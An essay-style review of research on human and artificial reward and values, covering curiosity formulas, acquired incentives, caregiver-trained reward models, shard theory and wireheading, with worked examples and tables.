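The largest difference came from a third simulation, which Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, added in a longer paper. A bird searches for a worm at the end of one of three corridors, and can't see the worm until it gets there. Once the bird has eaten it, a new worm appears in one of the other two corridors. The candidate reward functions combined a reward for having just eaten with a reward for doing something the bird had not done recently. The best combination was

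reward = 0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. An action that it last took ten steps ago brings 0.989 × 0.9, or about 0.89, which is six times the direct reward for eating. Even so, birds with this function ate an average of 409 worms in 10,000 steps. Birds that moved at random ate about 60, and birds that received reward only for eating ate about one.

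### Why fitness was not the best reward

The birds that were rewarded only for eating did so badly because their model of the world had no memory of recent events. They kept expecting worms where they had found them before, and the reward for eating gave them no reason to look anywhere else. The reward for variety made up for this defect without correcting the model.

The agents with boxes had a different problem. They didn't live long enough to learn the best policy from food alone. Singh and colleagues accept that a simple fitness-based reward would work for an agent with unlimited time, an unchanging environment and a learning method that is sure to find the best policy. They also quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argued that an agent with a complete understanding of the world would do best by maximising its expected number of descendants. Real animals have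 short lives and limited understanding. If people were rewarded only when a grandchild was born, the reward would come decades too late to teach them what to eat.

The simulations also suggest a division of labour between evolution and learning. Food is in boxes in every environment, so a reward for opening boxes is useful to every agent. But the boxes' positions differ between environments, so each agent has to learn them. Similarly, an innate reward for exploring could help far more children than an innate attraction to one particular well, because exploring could be useful in any village.

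These results show what selection could favour, but are weaker evidence of what it did favour in humans. The researchers chose the features that rewards could depend on, and included recency because they expected exploration to help. They then tested the candidates by brute force, which evolution can't do. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) simulates a more lifelike process. Agents inherit a reward function from a parent, and births and deaths depend on each agent's age and energy, without a central procedure for selecting the best agents.

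### The agent is only part of the animal

In textbook diagrams of reinforcement learning, an agent sends actions to an environment and receives states and rewards in return. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that an animal's brain has to generate its own reward signals, in a part he calls the critic. The agent is only the component that learns from these signals, not the whole animal, and the rest of the animal's body and brain belongs to that component's environment. The agent's "actions" can even include the release of a hormone.

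Because the critic is inside the animal, it can use information from the animal's memory as well as its body, and recalling a memory may be enough to trigger a reward signal. Curiosity therefore doesn't need a separate learning system. If the critic can detect that the animal has just learned something, it can reward that the same way it rewards food.

Since every reward signal comes from inside, Barto's argument also rules out defining intrinsic reward by its internal origin. He proposes a continuum on which a reward is more intrinsic when the behaviour it rewards contributes less directly to evolutionary success. Eating is near the extrinsic end and play is near the intrinsic end. Singh and colleagues point out that even sex is only a predictor of reproductive success. Most computational work uses "intrinsic reward" more narrowly, for reward that depends on what the agent knows or can do,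 and not on food, money or praise.

Butlin describes Barto's agent as a homunculus inside the mind, and notes that direct stimulation of the brain could give the agent a life full of reward. Such a life would not necessarily be good for the person.

### Novelty, prediction error and learning progress

Researchers have proposed many formulas for curiosity. Three of the main ones are:

- **Novelty.** The reward for a state falls as the agent visits it more often, for example as 1/√n on the nth visit.
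- **Prediction error.** The agent predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the distance between the prediction and the observation.
- **Learning progress.** The reward is the fall in prediction error as the agent learns.

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) trace the second and third formulas to two 1991 papers by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis stress that learning progress rewards an agent for improving its predictions, not for making correct ones. An agent rewarded for correct predictions could earn reward by staring at a blank wall.

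When something is impossible to predict, prediction error stays high even after learning progress stops. Suppose a child has two lamps, each with a button. One lights every time she presses its button, and the other lights on a random half of presses. At first she expects neither to light. She plays with each lamp in sessions of many presses, and after each session her estimate of how often it lights moves halfway towards the true frequency. Her estimate goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 for the reliable lamp, and from 0 to 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375 for the random one.

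The error is the average squared difference between her estimate, p, and the outcome, which is 1 if the lamp lights and 0 if it doesn't. The error is (1 − p)² for the reliable lamp and 0.25 + (p − 0.5)² for the random one. Progress is the fall in error from one session to the next.

| Session | Reliable lamp: error | Reliable lamp: progress | Random lamp: error | Random lamp: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
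| 1 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.188 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.313 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.047 | 0.266 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.254 | 0.003 |

If the child's reward is prediction error, the random lamp is more rewarding from the second session onwards, and it stays that way because its error can't fall below 0.25. If her reward is learning progress, the reliable lamp is more rewarding at first, but the rewards from both lamps fall towards zero and she moves on to something else. A novelty reward would decline equally for both lamps, since it depends only on how often she has played with them.

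### Curious machines

Prediction error can still work well where there is little noise. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari video games, with prediction error as the only reward. One version scored more points than a random player in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels. The agents also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

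Such agents learn much without a demonstrator, so inverse reinforcement learning isn't needed to explain their skills. But Burda and colleagues acknowledge that people design games to reward exploration. In a few games, the curious agents also did worse than random play. The researchers then put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

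Bhaskara and Wang tested the problem more directly. They built a grid of 900 cells, each of which displays a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In half of the grid, each cell always shows the same pattern. In the other half, the pattern changes at random on every visit, and even a perfect model has an average error of about √200 × 0.5, or 7.07. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well each agent's model predicted the learnable half:

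| Reward | Average error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Number of visits (novelty) | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 1.86 |

The agents with a prediction-error reward stopped visiting the learnable half within a few thousand steps. Learning progress did much better, but on average still worse than moving at random, which works well in a grid without obstacles. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the way this version measures progress, by comparing the error on a single observation before and after one update. That can mislead when the outcome is random. If the child's estimate for the random lamp is 0.5 and the lamp lights, raising the estimate to 0.75 fits that flash better but doesn't help her predict the next one. Bhaskara and Wang's own method, the last in the table,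 trains a second network to estimate how much error will always remain, and rewards only the error above that level.

Learning progress is therefore a good description of what a curious agent should seek, but any such agent, including a brain, would need some way to estimate it.

### Exploration without outside reward

Psychologists had evidence of intrinsic motivation long before these formulas existed. In the 1940s, the leading theory was Clark Hull's. He held that all motivation comes from bodily needs such as hunger, or from things an animal has learned to associate with satisfying them. On that theory, curiosity would be a learned value, like the token's.

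Several experiments that Barto reviews are hard to reconcile with this. In 1950, Harry Harlow and colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a complicated mechanical latch. The monkeys worked at it for many hours and learned to open it without error, though they received no food or water. Other monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach unfamiliar places. Animals also keep exploring when exploration is no longer paired with food, whereas a stimulus that has gained its appeal from food usually loses it when the food stops.

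In a 1957 experiment on what kind of novelty animals like, William Dember, Robert Earl and Noel Paradise placed rats, one at a time, in a figure-of-eight runway. One loop had horizontal stripes on its walls, which look much the same to a running rat, and the other had vertical stripes, which flicker past. Rats that at first preferred the horizontal stripes later spent most of their time with the vertical ones, while rats that began with the vertical stripes rarely switched. In a second version, the other loop had plain walls, which made the horizontal stripes the more complex pattern, and this time the rats shifted towards them.

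If rats preferred whatever they had seen least, both groups should have switched. The one-way shift fits better with a reward for learning progress, in which a simple pattern stops being rewarding once the rat has learned it, while a more complex one still leaves something to learn. This is an interpretation, since the experimenters recorded where the rats spent their time, not what they could predict. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* notes that animals sometimes avoid unfamiliar things, so a realistic reward function would have to balance curiosity against fear.

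According to BOLD's *What AI researchers can learn from children's learning*, children don't get stuck on unpredictable noise the way a robot might get stuck watching television static. They seem to prefer things of intermediate complexity. Infants and children also prefer situations where their own actions determine what happens, which may be why babies spend so long banging objects on tables.

This preference for control has led to a disagreement about what curiosity is for. Schmidhuber holds that its purpose is to build a better model of the world, and that control follows from good predictions. Barto thinks control came first in evolution and that prediction is useful only because it helps with control. For example, people can't change the weather, but a forecast is useful because it tells them when to take an umbrella. A baby who bangs a block learns both what it sounds like and how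 to make the sound, so her behaviour alone doesn't settle the question.

### Intrinsic does not mean innate

Children start exploring very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to associate it with food or comfort. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution builds in intrinsic rewards. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, agrees that curiosity, novelty and surprise motivate very young children even when they bring no other benefit, and considers these motives innate. He adds that experience can change the strength of any innate reward, sometimes greatly.

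This is reasonable evidence for some innate reward for exploration, but it doesn't show that every activity people pursue for its own sake is innately rewarding. Barto allows that learned rewards could motivate some behaviour that looks intrinsically motivated. "Intrinsic" describes what a reward depends on, while "innate" and "learned" describe how someone came to have it, so evidence that a reward is intrinsic doesn't show whether it is innate or learned.

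A reward for learning progress can make a fixed reward function appear to change, as the songbird's memory of its tutor can. An observer whose model left out the child's knowledge would infer that she had stopped liking lamps.

A ten-year-old might play chess for hours with no prize in view. Butlin thinks that progress in learning may be an innate reward. If she plays because she has learned that chess provides this reward, she should lose interest when she stops improving. If she plays because it has always pleased her father, she should lose interest when he stops caring about it. If chess has become a reward in itself, she may keep playing after both her progress and her father's interest have ended.

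## The view that people acquire new rewards during life

According to the innate view, chess cannot have become a reward in itself for the ten-year-old. A rival view is that evolution supplies some rewards and experience adds others.

The psychologist Francesco Rigoli gives the fullest statement of this rival view. He distinguishes means from ends, which are outcomes with a reward of their own. Someone who opens a fridge to get chocolate values the open fridge only as a means. Rigoli uses "innate incentives" for ends that evolution supplies and "acquired incentives" for outcomes that were neutral at first but became ends through learning. If an open fridge became an acquired incentive, a person would want the fridge open even when it was empty.

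He proposes two main ways that people acquire new rewards. In conditioned reinforcement, something becomes rewarding through repeated pairing with something that is already rewarding. In what he calls imitative incentive learning, a person adopts a goal that someone else pursues.

Rigoli and Butlin disagree partly because they use "reward function" differently. Butlin's definition makes a human reward function innate, while Rigoli means the numbers a person uses in planning, wherever they came from. They also disagree about the factual question of whether people pursue some learned goals regardless of what those goals bring them.

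### The variety of human ends

People differ widely in what they live for. Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, contrasts Alexander the Great, who wanted to conquer territory, with Socrates, who wanted to find the truth through discussion, and Anthony of Egypt, who spent most of his life alone in the desert to be closer to God. In *Value Internalization*, Frieda Rong and Max Kleiman-Weiner give more ordinary examples. Some people find spicy food painful, while others find food without spice tasteless. Some adults encourage curiosity in children, while others try to suppress it. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner accept that many desires are innate, but conclude from this diversity that learning must have a substantial role in what people find rewarding.

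They also doubt that differences in physical surroundings could explain the variety of goals, because people in the same surroundings can pursue many different ones. Players of the same video game may try for the highest score, finish as fast as they can, explore every corner, or invent their own game within it.

The variety of people's goals is a good argument against the idea that evolution fixes those goals in detail, but a much weaker one against the innate view, which also predicts variety. An innate wish for admiration could lead a boy to war in one society and to scholarship in another. Even Anthony may have valued solitude as a means of winning God's approval.

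Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, propose a way a society could give its members new ends. They assume that innate incentives are the same everywhere and that cultures differ in the acquired ones. Their main example is a serf in medieval France. If the local lord punishes him for disobedience, or he sees a neighbour punished, he comes to treat obedience as an end. Folk tales can have a similar effect, as when he learns from *Little Red Riding Hood* that it is important to be shrewd. He also adopts ends from people around him, more readily from other serfs than from nobles, whom he sees as a different kind of person.

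In their account, a change in the structure of society gives people new experiences of reward and punishment, which shift their values. Imitation slows this shift because most of the people available to imitate still hold the old values. This might explain why some taboos persist long after losing any obvious function.

One historical case offered for this view is the Black Death, which killed about a third of Europe's population and left the surviving peasants with more bargaining power. Some historians think that peasants then came to covet freedom, and they revolted often in the following decades. But the innate view can explain this at least as well. Serfs who had obeyed only to avoid punishment would also have rebelled once their lords were weaker, whereas obedience that had become an end in itself should have lasted for some time after the lords lost power. The revolts were spread over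 decades, so they don't clearly favour either account.

Rigoli and Lennon discuss a competing theory of cultural evolution, which they call the Intermediate Payoff Model. In this theory, all ends are innate. A hunter chooses an arrow design for its accuracy without thinking about food each time, but he still wants accuracy only as a means to food. Rigoli and Lennon think this theory leaves out acquired incentives, but they admit that it is often hard to tell an acquired incentive from a means to an innate end. For example, someone who copies a prestigious person's haircut may have come to like the haircut, or may only want to be liked.

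### Why evolution might turn means into ends

Rigoli argues that evolution let people care about things that merely lead to food, and not only about food itself, because planning is difficult. A chess player can't work through every sequence of moves to the end of the game, and Rigoli suggests that hunting was no less complex. Treating a promising intermediate position as an end in itself makes the planning problem smaller.

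Suppose a plan has six steps with ten options at each, giving a million (10⁶) possible plans. A planner who first aims for a particular position after three steps has to search only 1,000 (10³) sequences to get there and another 1,000 for the rest of the way, or 2,000 in total. Computer scientists use subgoals like this for the same reason. Rigoli thinks money could work this way in everyday life because it leads to good things in most contexts, so a person can save effort by seeking money without working out each time what it will buy.

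The simulated animals' penalty for thirst was a similar shortcut, but it evolved over many generations, whereas a person would acquire a new reward within one lifetime. Rigoli and Lennon acknowledge that acquired rewards have a drawback. If the world changes and money no longer buys anything, someone who wants it for its own sake will keep collecting it.

However, a planner could save the same effort without acquiring a new reward. If it has stored a value of 9 for the token, it can stop its search when it reaches the token, and its reward function doesn't change. So the effort of planning explains why a brain would store values, but it doesn't show that stored values become rewards.

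Rigoli replies that an acquired incentive is a stored, or cached, value of this kind. The brain builds it up through experience and does not recalculate it when circumstances change. It then enters the reward function that the person uses for planning. Rigoli expects some critics to object that a cached value can't, by definition, be part of a reward function, but he considers this too strict. He seems right that the definition shouldn't settle the matter. A person who plans how to get tokens without considering what they are for treats them as an end for as long as the stored value lasts.

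### Abstract ends

Researchers have mostly studied conditioned reinforcement with concrete cues such as lights and tones. Many of the things people care about most, such as generosity or humility, are abstract, and Rigoli offers a tentative account of how they could become ends in themselves. He imagines a person who has earned approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to his parents, and who has come to value all three for their own sake. The person's brain then infers that what they have in common, "respecting tradition", is the underlying incentive. The person then pursues tradition in general, even in situations where nobody has rewarded him for it.

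Rigoli stresses that this is speculative and that nobody has tested it. The inference also has the same problem as IRL, because several ends fit the same list. "Pleasing my parents" might explain the services, the clothes and the deference just as well, and the two ends would lead to different behaviour if his parents left the church.

Rigoli's earlier paper models a similar process mathematically, using Alexander as its example. Alexander considers three possible purposes in life. Each purpose specifies what he should do in each setting, and each action has some probability of bringing an innate reward, such as admiration. Rigoli invented the numbers, and the averages assume that Alexander expects to be in each setting equally often.

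| Purpose | On the battlefield | At the palace | In the public square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | Charge: 0.9 | Motivate the nobles: 0.4 | Parade: 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Philosophy | Flee: 0.2 | Talk to philosophers: 0.4 | Talk to philosophers: 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Luxury | Flee: 0.2 | Drink: 0.6 | Court women: 0.3 | 0.37 |

Alexander chooses conquest because it brings the most reward overall, though the full model also includes how attractive each purpose seemed to him beforehand. He then pursues conquest everywhere, even at the palace, where drinking would be more rewarding. Rigoli holds that conquest is now an end in itself. But the equations only explain why Alexander picks conquest, which is a judgement about means. The model assumes that he then stops caring whether conquest brings admiration.

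### A caregiver who leaves

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's model includes a mechanism for this step. They start with a parent's praise, which can teach a child to behave in a certain way. But the parent won't always be there, and an ordinary reinforcement learner abandons a behaviour once the reward for it stops.

Their simulated learner lives on a 5-by-5 grid with a green square and three obstacles, all in random positions. It can turn on the spot or move forward, and it has 20 steps in each episode. Every forward move costs it 0.045. A caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches the green square, and does nothing else. The ordinary learner's utility is

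U = R_e + R_s

where R_e is reward from the environment, which here is only the cost of moving, and R_s is social reward from the caregiver. Ignoring discounting, a trip of four moves earns 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22.

While the caregiver was present, the ordinary learner improved to nearly the best possible performance. When the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, the learner's performance quickly fell to zero. Giving up was correct under its own reward function, because the same trip earns −0.18 without the caregiver and the learner does better by staying where it is.

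A second learner also had an internal reward model, a neural network that predicts social reward from the current state and action. While the caregiver was there, the learner stored the rewards she gave and trained the network on them. After she left, the network's predictions replaced her:

U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when she is absent, and R_i is the internal reward. If the network has learned well, reaching the green square still gives a reward of about 0.4. After the caregiver left, this learner continued with no measurable loss in performance.

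Carrying on could be habit, but another test separated habit from reward. The researchers trained learners for 6,000 episodes on grids with one obstacle, then moved them to grids with five. One copy could not learn any further and had to rely on its old policy. Another practised for 6,000 more episodes with only the internal reward to guide it to the goal. It did significantly better than the first copy, and about as well as a learner that still received the caregiver's real rewards. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner argue that the reward model can work in a new place before the policy does, because predicting the reward for a single step is easier than choosing a whole sequence of steps. A learner can therefore use an internal reward to learn things that its caregiver never taught it.

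A learner can also acquire the wrong rewards from a caregiver's feedback. When the researchers trained the network on only a twelfth of the data, the learner's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the learner reached the green square less often. In one example it moved in loops that its network wrongly scored as rewarding. Each doubling of the feedback cut the network's error about tenfold. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that this could help explain when a child is ready for independence. If B(n) is the benefit of a reward model trained on n pieces of feedback, and C(n) is the burden of giving that feedback, a child is ready once another piece would add less to B than to C.

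In a final experiment, the caregiver rewarded the learner when a second player reached the green square. A boulder blocked the second player's path, and only the learner could move it. After the caregiver left at 2,400 episodes, the ordinary learner stopped helping, but the one with an internal reward model kept moving boulders for the second player in new grids. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to the "warm glow" that people feel when they help someone.

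In all of these experiments, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner receives the rewards themselves and fits a function to them, which is more accurately called reward learning. It does not use IRL, because the caregiver never demonstrates a route to the green square for it to interpret. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction between IRL, which uses expert demonstrations, and learning from explicit feedback, which may be unreliable.

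People could also learn to care about others without acquiring a new reward, if what they learn is a limit on their actions. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) simulates a mother who teaches a child a measure of care, only during its upbringing. This measure limits what the child may do, and the child's own reward only ranks the actions that remain. The paper proves that a learner that pursues only its own reward would behave identically in two worlds that look the same to it and reward it equally, even if an action that helps someone in one world harms them in the other.

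### Praise as information

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner treats praise as a reward to collect. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that people often treat praise as information from a teacher. In one example, a mentor praises Allen for writing short, clear sentences. After Allen graduates, the mentor stops reading his work, but Allen keeps writing that way because he now finds it satisfying. If he had written clearly only to get praise, we would expect him to have stopped.

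When a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys, he might have any of three aims. He might be offering her an incentive. He might be telling her that sharing is worthwhile for reasons she can't yet see, for example that it leads to lasting friendships. She then learns the value of sharing from him rather than from experience, and she has no reason to change her mind if he later stops praising her. Or he might want her to find sharing rewarding in itself, a change that Ho and colleagues call "reward update".

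They think that an animal learning alone has no good reason to update its rewards. Any reason would depend on something it already finds rewarding, so it could learn a new value instead, which would also adjust if the world changed. But a child has other people to learn from. If the healthiest adults she knows love avocados, she may benefit from acquiring the same taste. Others may also trust her more if they can see that she enjoys sharing for its own sake.

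The best evidence that people use praise as information comes from how they teach. Suppose an owner gives a dog a biscuit for every step along the path towards the house, and nothing for a step back. A dog that treats the biscuits as a sign that it is going the right way will walk to the house, but one that wants as many biscuits as possible will keep walking back and forth, earning one every two steps. To prevent this, the owner would have to give fewer biscuits along the way or punish backward steps enough to cancel the gain. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked participants to train virtual dogs on a task of this kind. Over three sets of experiments, they found that people had a strong bias towards using rewards and punishments as signals, even though a dog that maximised reward could exploit this. People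 seem to view punishment similarly. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as a harmful one.

These experiments tested what teachers expect, so they are only indirect evidence about learners. Ho and colleagues cite studies of learners in which the effects of feedback outlasted the feedback. Children who received praise or stickers for eating a vegetable they disliked were still eating more of it three months after the rewards ended, compared with children who had only been given the vegetable. Boys aged 8 to 11 whom adults had praised or scolded for giving away their winnings still behaved accordingly two weeks later. Four- and five-year-olds often kept to their mother's rules when she was out of the room, and mild, occasional feedback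 was associated with better results than constant rewards and punishments. We would expect that last finding if feedback is information, since information doesn't need constant repetition. But it is a correlation, and mothers of easy-going children may have less need to punish them.

None of these studies shows that the children acquired a new reward. A child who believes what adults tell her about vegetables might keep eating them for the sake of her health. Chilli is a more convincing case because its burn is innately unpleasant, yet many people come to enjoy it. Researchers have found it extremely hard to get rats to like chilli, and Ho and colleagues infer that people acquire the taste by a distinct social mechanism. A strict defender of the innate view could still answer, as with black coffee, that other pleasures outweigh the burn.

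### The reply from the innate view

Defenders of the innate view can point out that Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner starts with an unlearned social reward. The paper explicitly assumes that learners are "socially motivated" and includes R_s in the utility function before the learner has learned anything. A learner that did not care about the caregiver's approval would never have gone to the green square to get it. The rule that replaces the caregiver's rewards with the network's predictions is also built in. The complete formula for U stays the same throughout the learner's life, and only the network changes. As with the songbird's memory of its tutor, one can count the network as part of the learner's state and say that its reward function never changed.

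This reply is correct about the model, and it probably applies to people too. It would be hard to use praise to raise a child who was born not caring how anyone reacted to her. Ho and colleagues' account requires a weaker assumption, since a child can learn from praise as information without enjoying it. But she still has to be disposed to trust her teachers, and Ho and colleagues suggest that this disposition could be innate.

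However, the reply doesn't show that everything the learner later pursues is a means to approval. Once the caregiver has gone, the learner can't get her approval, and its calculations don't include her coming back. It goes to the green square because its network assigns reward to being there. A different caregiver could have trained the same network to reward a red square, or moving boulders with no one behind them. The learner's innate rule leaves almost all of its goals open, whereas the songbird's leaves only a song to be filled in from memory. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner think evolution may have favoured such an open-ended rule because the values of every culture, including complex rituals, could not have been predicted.

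## The view that values are shaped or revealed by reward

Writers disagree about whether the network in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner counts as part of its reward function, but both sides identify a person's values by asking which outcomes carry reward. They treat anything else she cares about as a forecast of reward. Several writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, have proposed other accounts, partly because a machine can't learn human values until someone has said what they are. In these accounts, reward forms a person's values or gives her evidence about them, but it isn't what she values.

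### Concepts with feelings attached

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, begins by rejecting the economist's view that values are preferences revealed by choices. In the Less Is More test, a child points at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and receives the tray she did not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. An observer who inferred their preferences from these choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

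Sotala proposes instead that human values are mental representations that encode the brain's value function, because each carries a good or bad feeling that varies with context. If an action brings reward in one situation, and four other situations are each one step away from it, an animal that learns well should come to treat those four as alike, since they are worth about the same. Sotala compares this to a program that DeepMind trained to play Atari games, which represented two Space Invaders screens similarly if they were worth about the same, even when they looked different. He suggests that in people, the feeling attached to a concept stores part of its value, and they come to value the concept for its own sake.

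Feelings seem to spread from their source back to the events that lead to it, as learned values would. Someone who fears snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, and later grow anxious about any occasion where a friend might suggest one. Feelings also depend on the state of the body. Rats normally dislike an intensely salty taste, but rats that are short of salt want it even if they have never tasted it while short of salt.

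So far this is close to the example of the token and its learned value of 9. Sotala goes further by dividing values into instrumental ones, which lose their appeal when they stop leading to reward, and intrinsic ones, which keep it. He doesn't say what puts a concept in one group or the other, which is much of what people who hold the innate and acquired views disagree about. He admits that the framework is not specific enough to make new predictions, and that it doesn't fully explain why people act against higher-order desires, such as an addict's desire to quit. It also concentrates on what people like, while the brain has partly separate processes for wanting and liking. Sotala offers a preliminary guess that things people want without liking matter less to them.

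### Shard theory

In 2022 Quintin Pope, a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, dropped the requirement that a value has to estimate anything. Their shard theory defines a value as an influence on decisions that is active in some contexts and not in others. They call each such influence a shard. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* uses friendship as its example, and the process runs roughly like this:

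1. A friend smiles, and innate circuits in the person's brain produce reward.
2. The brain assigns credit. It picks out the thoughts and decisions that led up to the reward, such as deciding to meet or telling a joke, and makes them more likely in similar situations.
3. After enough of these events, the person has a friendship shard. When the friend is nearby, it inclines her to spend time with him.
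4. As she learns more about the world, the shard influences her plans as well as her immediate actions. Bose (2024), in *Shard theory: is it true for humans?*, retells Pope and Turner's story of a baby who learns to grab a juice pouch, then to move around looking for one, and then to model where one might be.
5. Several shards can be active at once, and they compete. A shard for staying healthy might steer someone away from a sweet shop before the shard for sweets becomes active.

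The neuroscientist Beren Millidge describes shards as cached behaviours in *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022), and argues that they follow directly from policy gradients, a standard family of algorithms. In a simple version, a learner has one weight, w, for visiting the friend, and visits with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). After each visit, it adds r × (1 − p) to the weight, where r is the reward. If w starts at 0, p is 0.5. One smile, with r = 1, raises w to 0.5 and p to 0.62. A second smile raises w to 0.88 and p to 0.71.

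This learner becomes more likely to visit without ever storing a prediction that a visit will bring a smile. Its 0.88 doesn't estimate anything, so it can't be wrong in the way the animal's 9 for the token can, by overestimating or underestimating future reward.

Pope described values more fully in a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety. He said that some values affect which plans come to mind, and others affect how people rank those plans. For example, someone who wonders how to get his mother out of a burning building thinks first of firefighters carrying her to safety. He is unlikely to think of an explosion that throws her body clear, though that would also get her out. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that people also think first of whatever is easy or familiar, which hardly seems like a value. Pope answered that people endorse some of their tendencies more than others,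 partly because of how those around them react. A programmer might happily take a pill that made her better at one programming language than another, but not one that made her a worse person. This distinction is sensible, but it requires people to have opinions about their own shards, and the five steps above don't explain where those opinions come from.

### Refusing the button

Bose recounts how researchers discovered the brain's reward circuits when an electrode ended up in the wrong part of a rat's brain. Rats that could switch on the current by pressing a lever did so to exhaustion, ignoring food and water even when close to death. If people simply learned to maximise reward, a similar device should tempt everyone, yet many people say they would refuse it. AI researchers use the term "wireheading" for an agent stimulating its own reward system in this way.

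Turner attributes the refusal to the shards a person already has. Past rewards have strengthened a dog lover's thoughts about feeding and walking her dog, but she has never pressed such a button, so no reward has strengthened the thought of pressing one. She can foresee that one press would make her want to press again, until she spent all day at the button while the dog went hungry. Her shards favour futures in which the dog is well, so they count against pressing. The promise of enormous reward does little to change her mind, because her shards are mostly about dogs and friends, not reward.

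On this account, it matters that she understood the button before she tried it. If she had come across it as a toddler, she might have ended up like the rats. Byrnes makes a similar point in the discussion of LawrenceC's summary of shard theory, saying that he avoids cocaine because he knows he would become addicted and doesn't want to be.

But Byrnes explains motivation with a learned value function, so refusal is weak evidence for shards in particular. A woman who has never pressed the button hasn't learned a value for it from experience, but she may already attach a very negative value to the thought of becoming an addict. Some theorems show that a reinforcement learner will end up with the policy that brings the most reward, but they assume, as Turner stresses, that it keeps trying every option, which people don't do. Refusal therefore counts against the idea that people are perfect reward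 maximisers, an idea that an advocate of the innate view doesn't have to accept.

A reply to *When is reward ever the optimization target* raises a different problem, which is that Turner's argument about reward covers only learners that don't plan with a model of the world, and people do plan, especially when a decision is important. A planner could work out that the button brings reward and seek it out for that reason. Turner's dog owner also needs foresight, so the explanation depends on how she uses it, which a theory of reinforced habits doesn't settle.

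Turner allows that people may care about reward. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. In the discussion of LawrenceC's summary, he gave about a 60% chance that agents come to care about reward at least somewhat for its own sake. He thought that people do, but said he was confused about people.

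### Does a shard explain more than a value function?

*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes shard theory as both a theory of human values and a general way of thinking about alignment. It concludes that the theory can't yet explain how trained agents form values, because it makes too few concrete, formal predictions. The human version has the same weakness, since it doesn't specify how similar two situations have to be for the same shard to be active, or how to count a person's shards. One thing that puzzled Millidge when he first read about the theory was why behaviour should splinter into separate shards at all, even if it consists of cached responses.

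Bose compares shard theory with neuroscience and finds that it fits conditioning quite well. In one experiment she describes, people searched for circles of particular colours, some of which earned them money. Those colours later drew their attention, more strongly in people who released more dopamine. But conditioning is only one kind of learning, and Bose objects that the theory leaves out deliberate control of attention, and that most of the concepts behind people's long-term plans probably come from what others have told or shown them. She points out that a dog with the same experiences as a child would grow up with different values, so the structure of the brain must matter.

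Shard theory can answer some of these objections. The dog has different innate rewards from the child, which the theory allows. Pope also told AXRP that genes do give the cortex some structure at birth, though he thinks this structure contains little information about behaviour. The shard for staying healthy is meant to explain deliberate control. Bose replies that if such a plan were certain to win, nobody would need to diet. But in shard theory the plan has to compete with the craving, so we should expect some diets to fail. Imitation is the hardest case, because if a child comes to want something that she has only seen or heard about, there was no reward for the brain to assign credit for, and the process cannot start.

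A value function already explains much of what shards are supposed to explain. V(s) depends on the situation, so it can be high for a visit when the friend is nearby and low when he is abroad. Shards and value functions can also work together, since in actor-critic learning a value function trains the policy. A comment on *RL training processes create actors, not graders* notes that such a learner strengthens an action if it leads to a state with a higher estimated value than the last one. The learner could therefore come to favour actions that once seemed to bring it closer to reward but never helped it get any.

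There is good evidence that the brain makes estimates of this kind. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) cites 1997 work that linked dopamine activity to the difference between the value an animal expected and what it found. If that is right, people have a value function whether or not they also have shards.

### Learning and learning about

In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell start from things people say about themselves. Someone might say she expected to want something but found it "pretty meh" once she tried it. She is reporting a mistake, so she must have had a belief about what she would want.

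Wentworth and Lorell distinguish "learning" from "learning about". A system learns if its behaviour adapts to its surroundings, as the learner with the single weight does. It learns about something only if it has an internal representation of that thing and updates that representation to match. They think that people learn about their own values in this second sense. Facts about the world don't by themselves show what is worth wanting, so people need some other evidence about their values, and Wentworth and Lorell argue that this evidence is reward.

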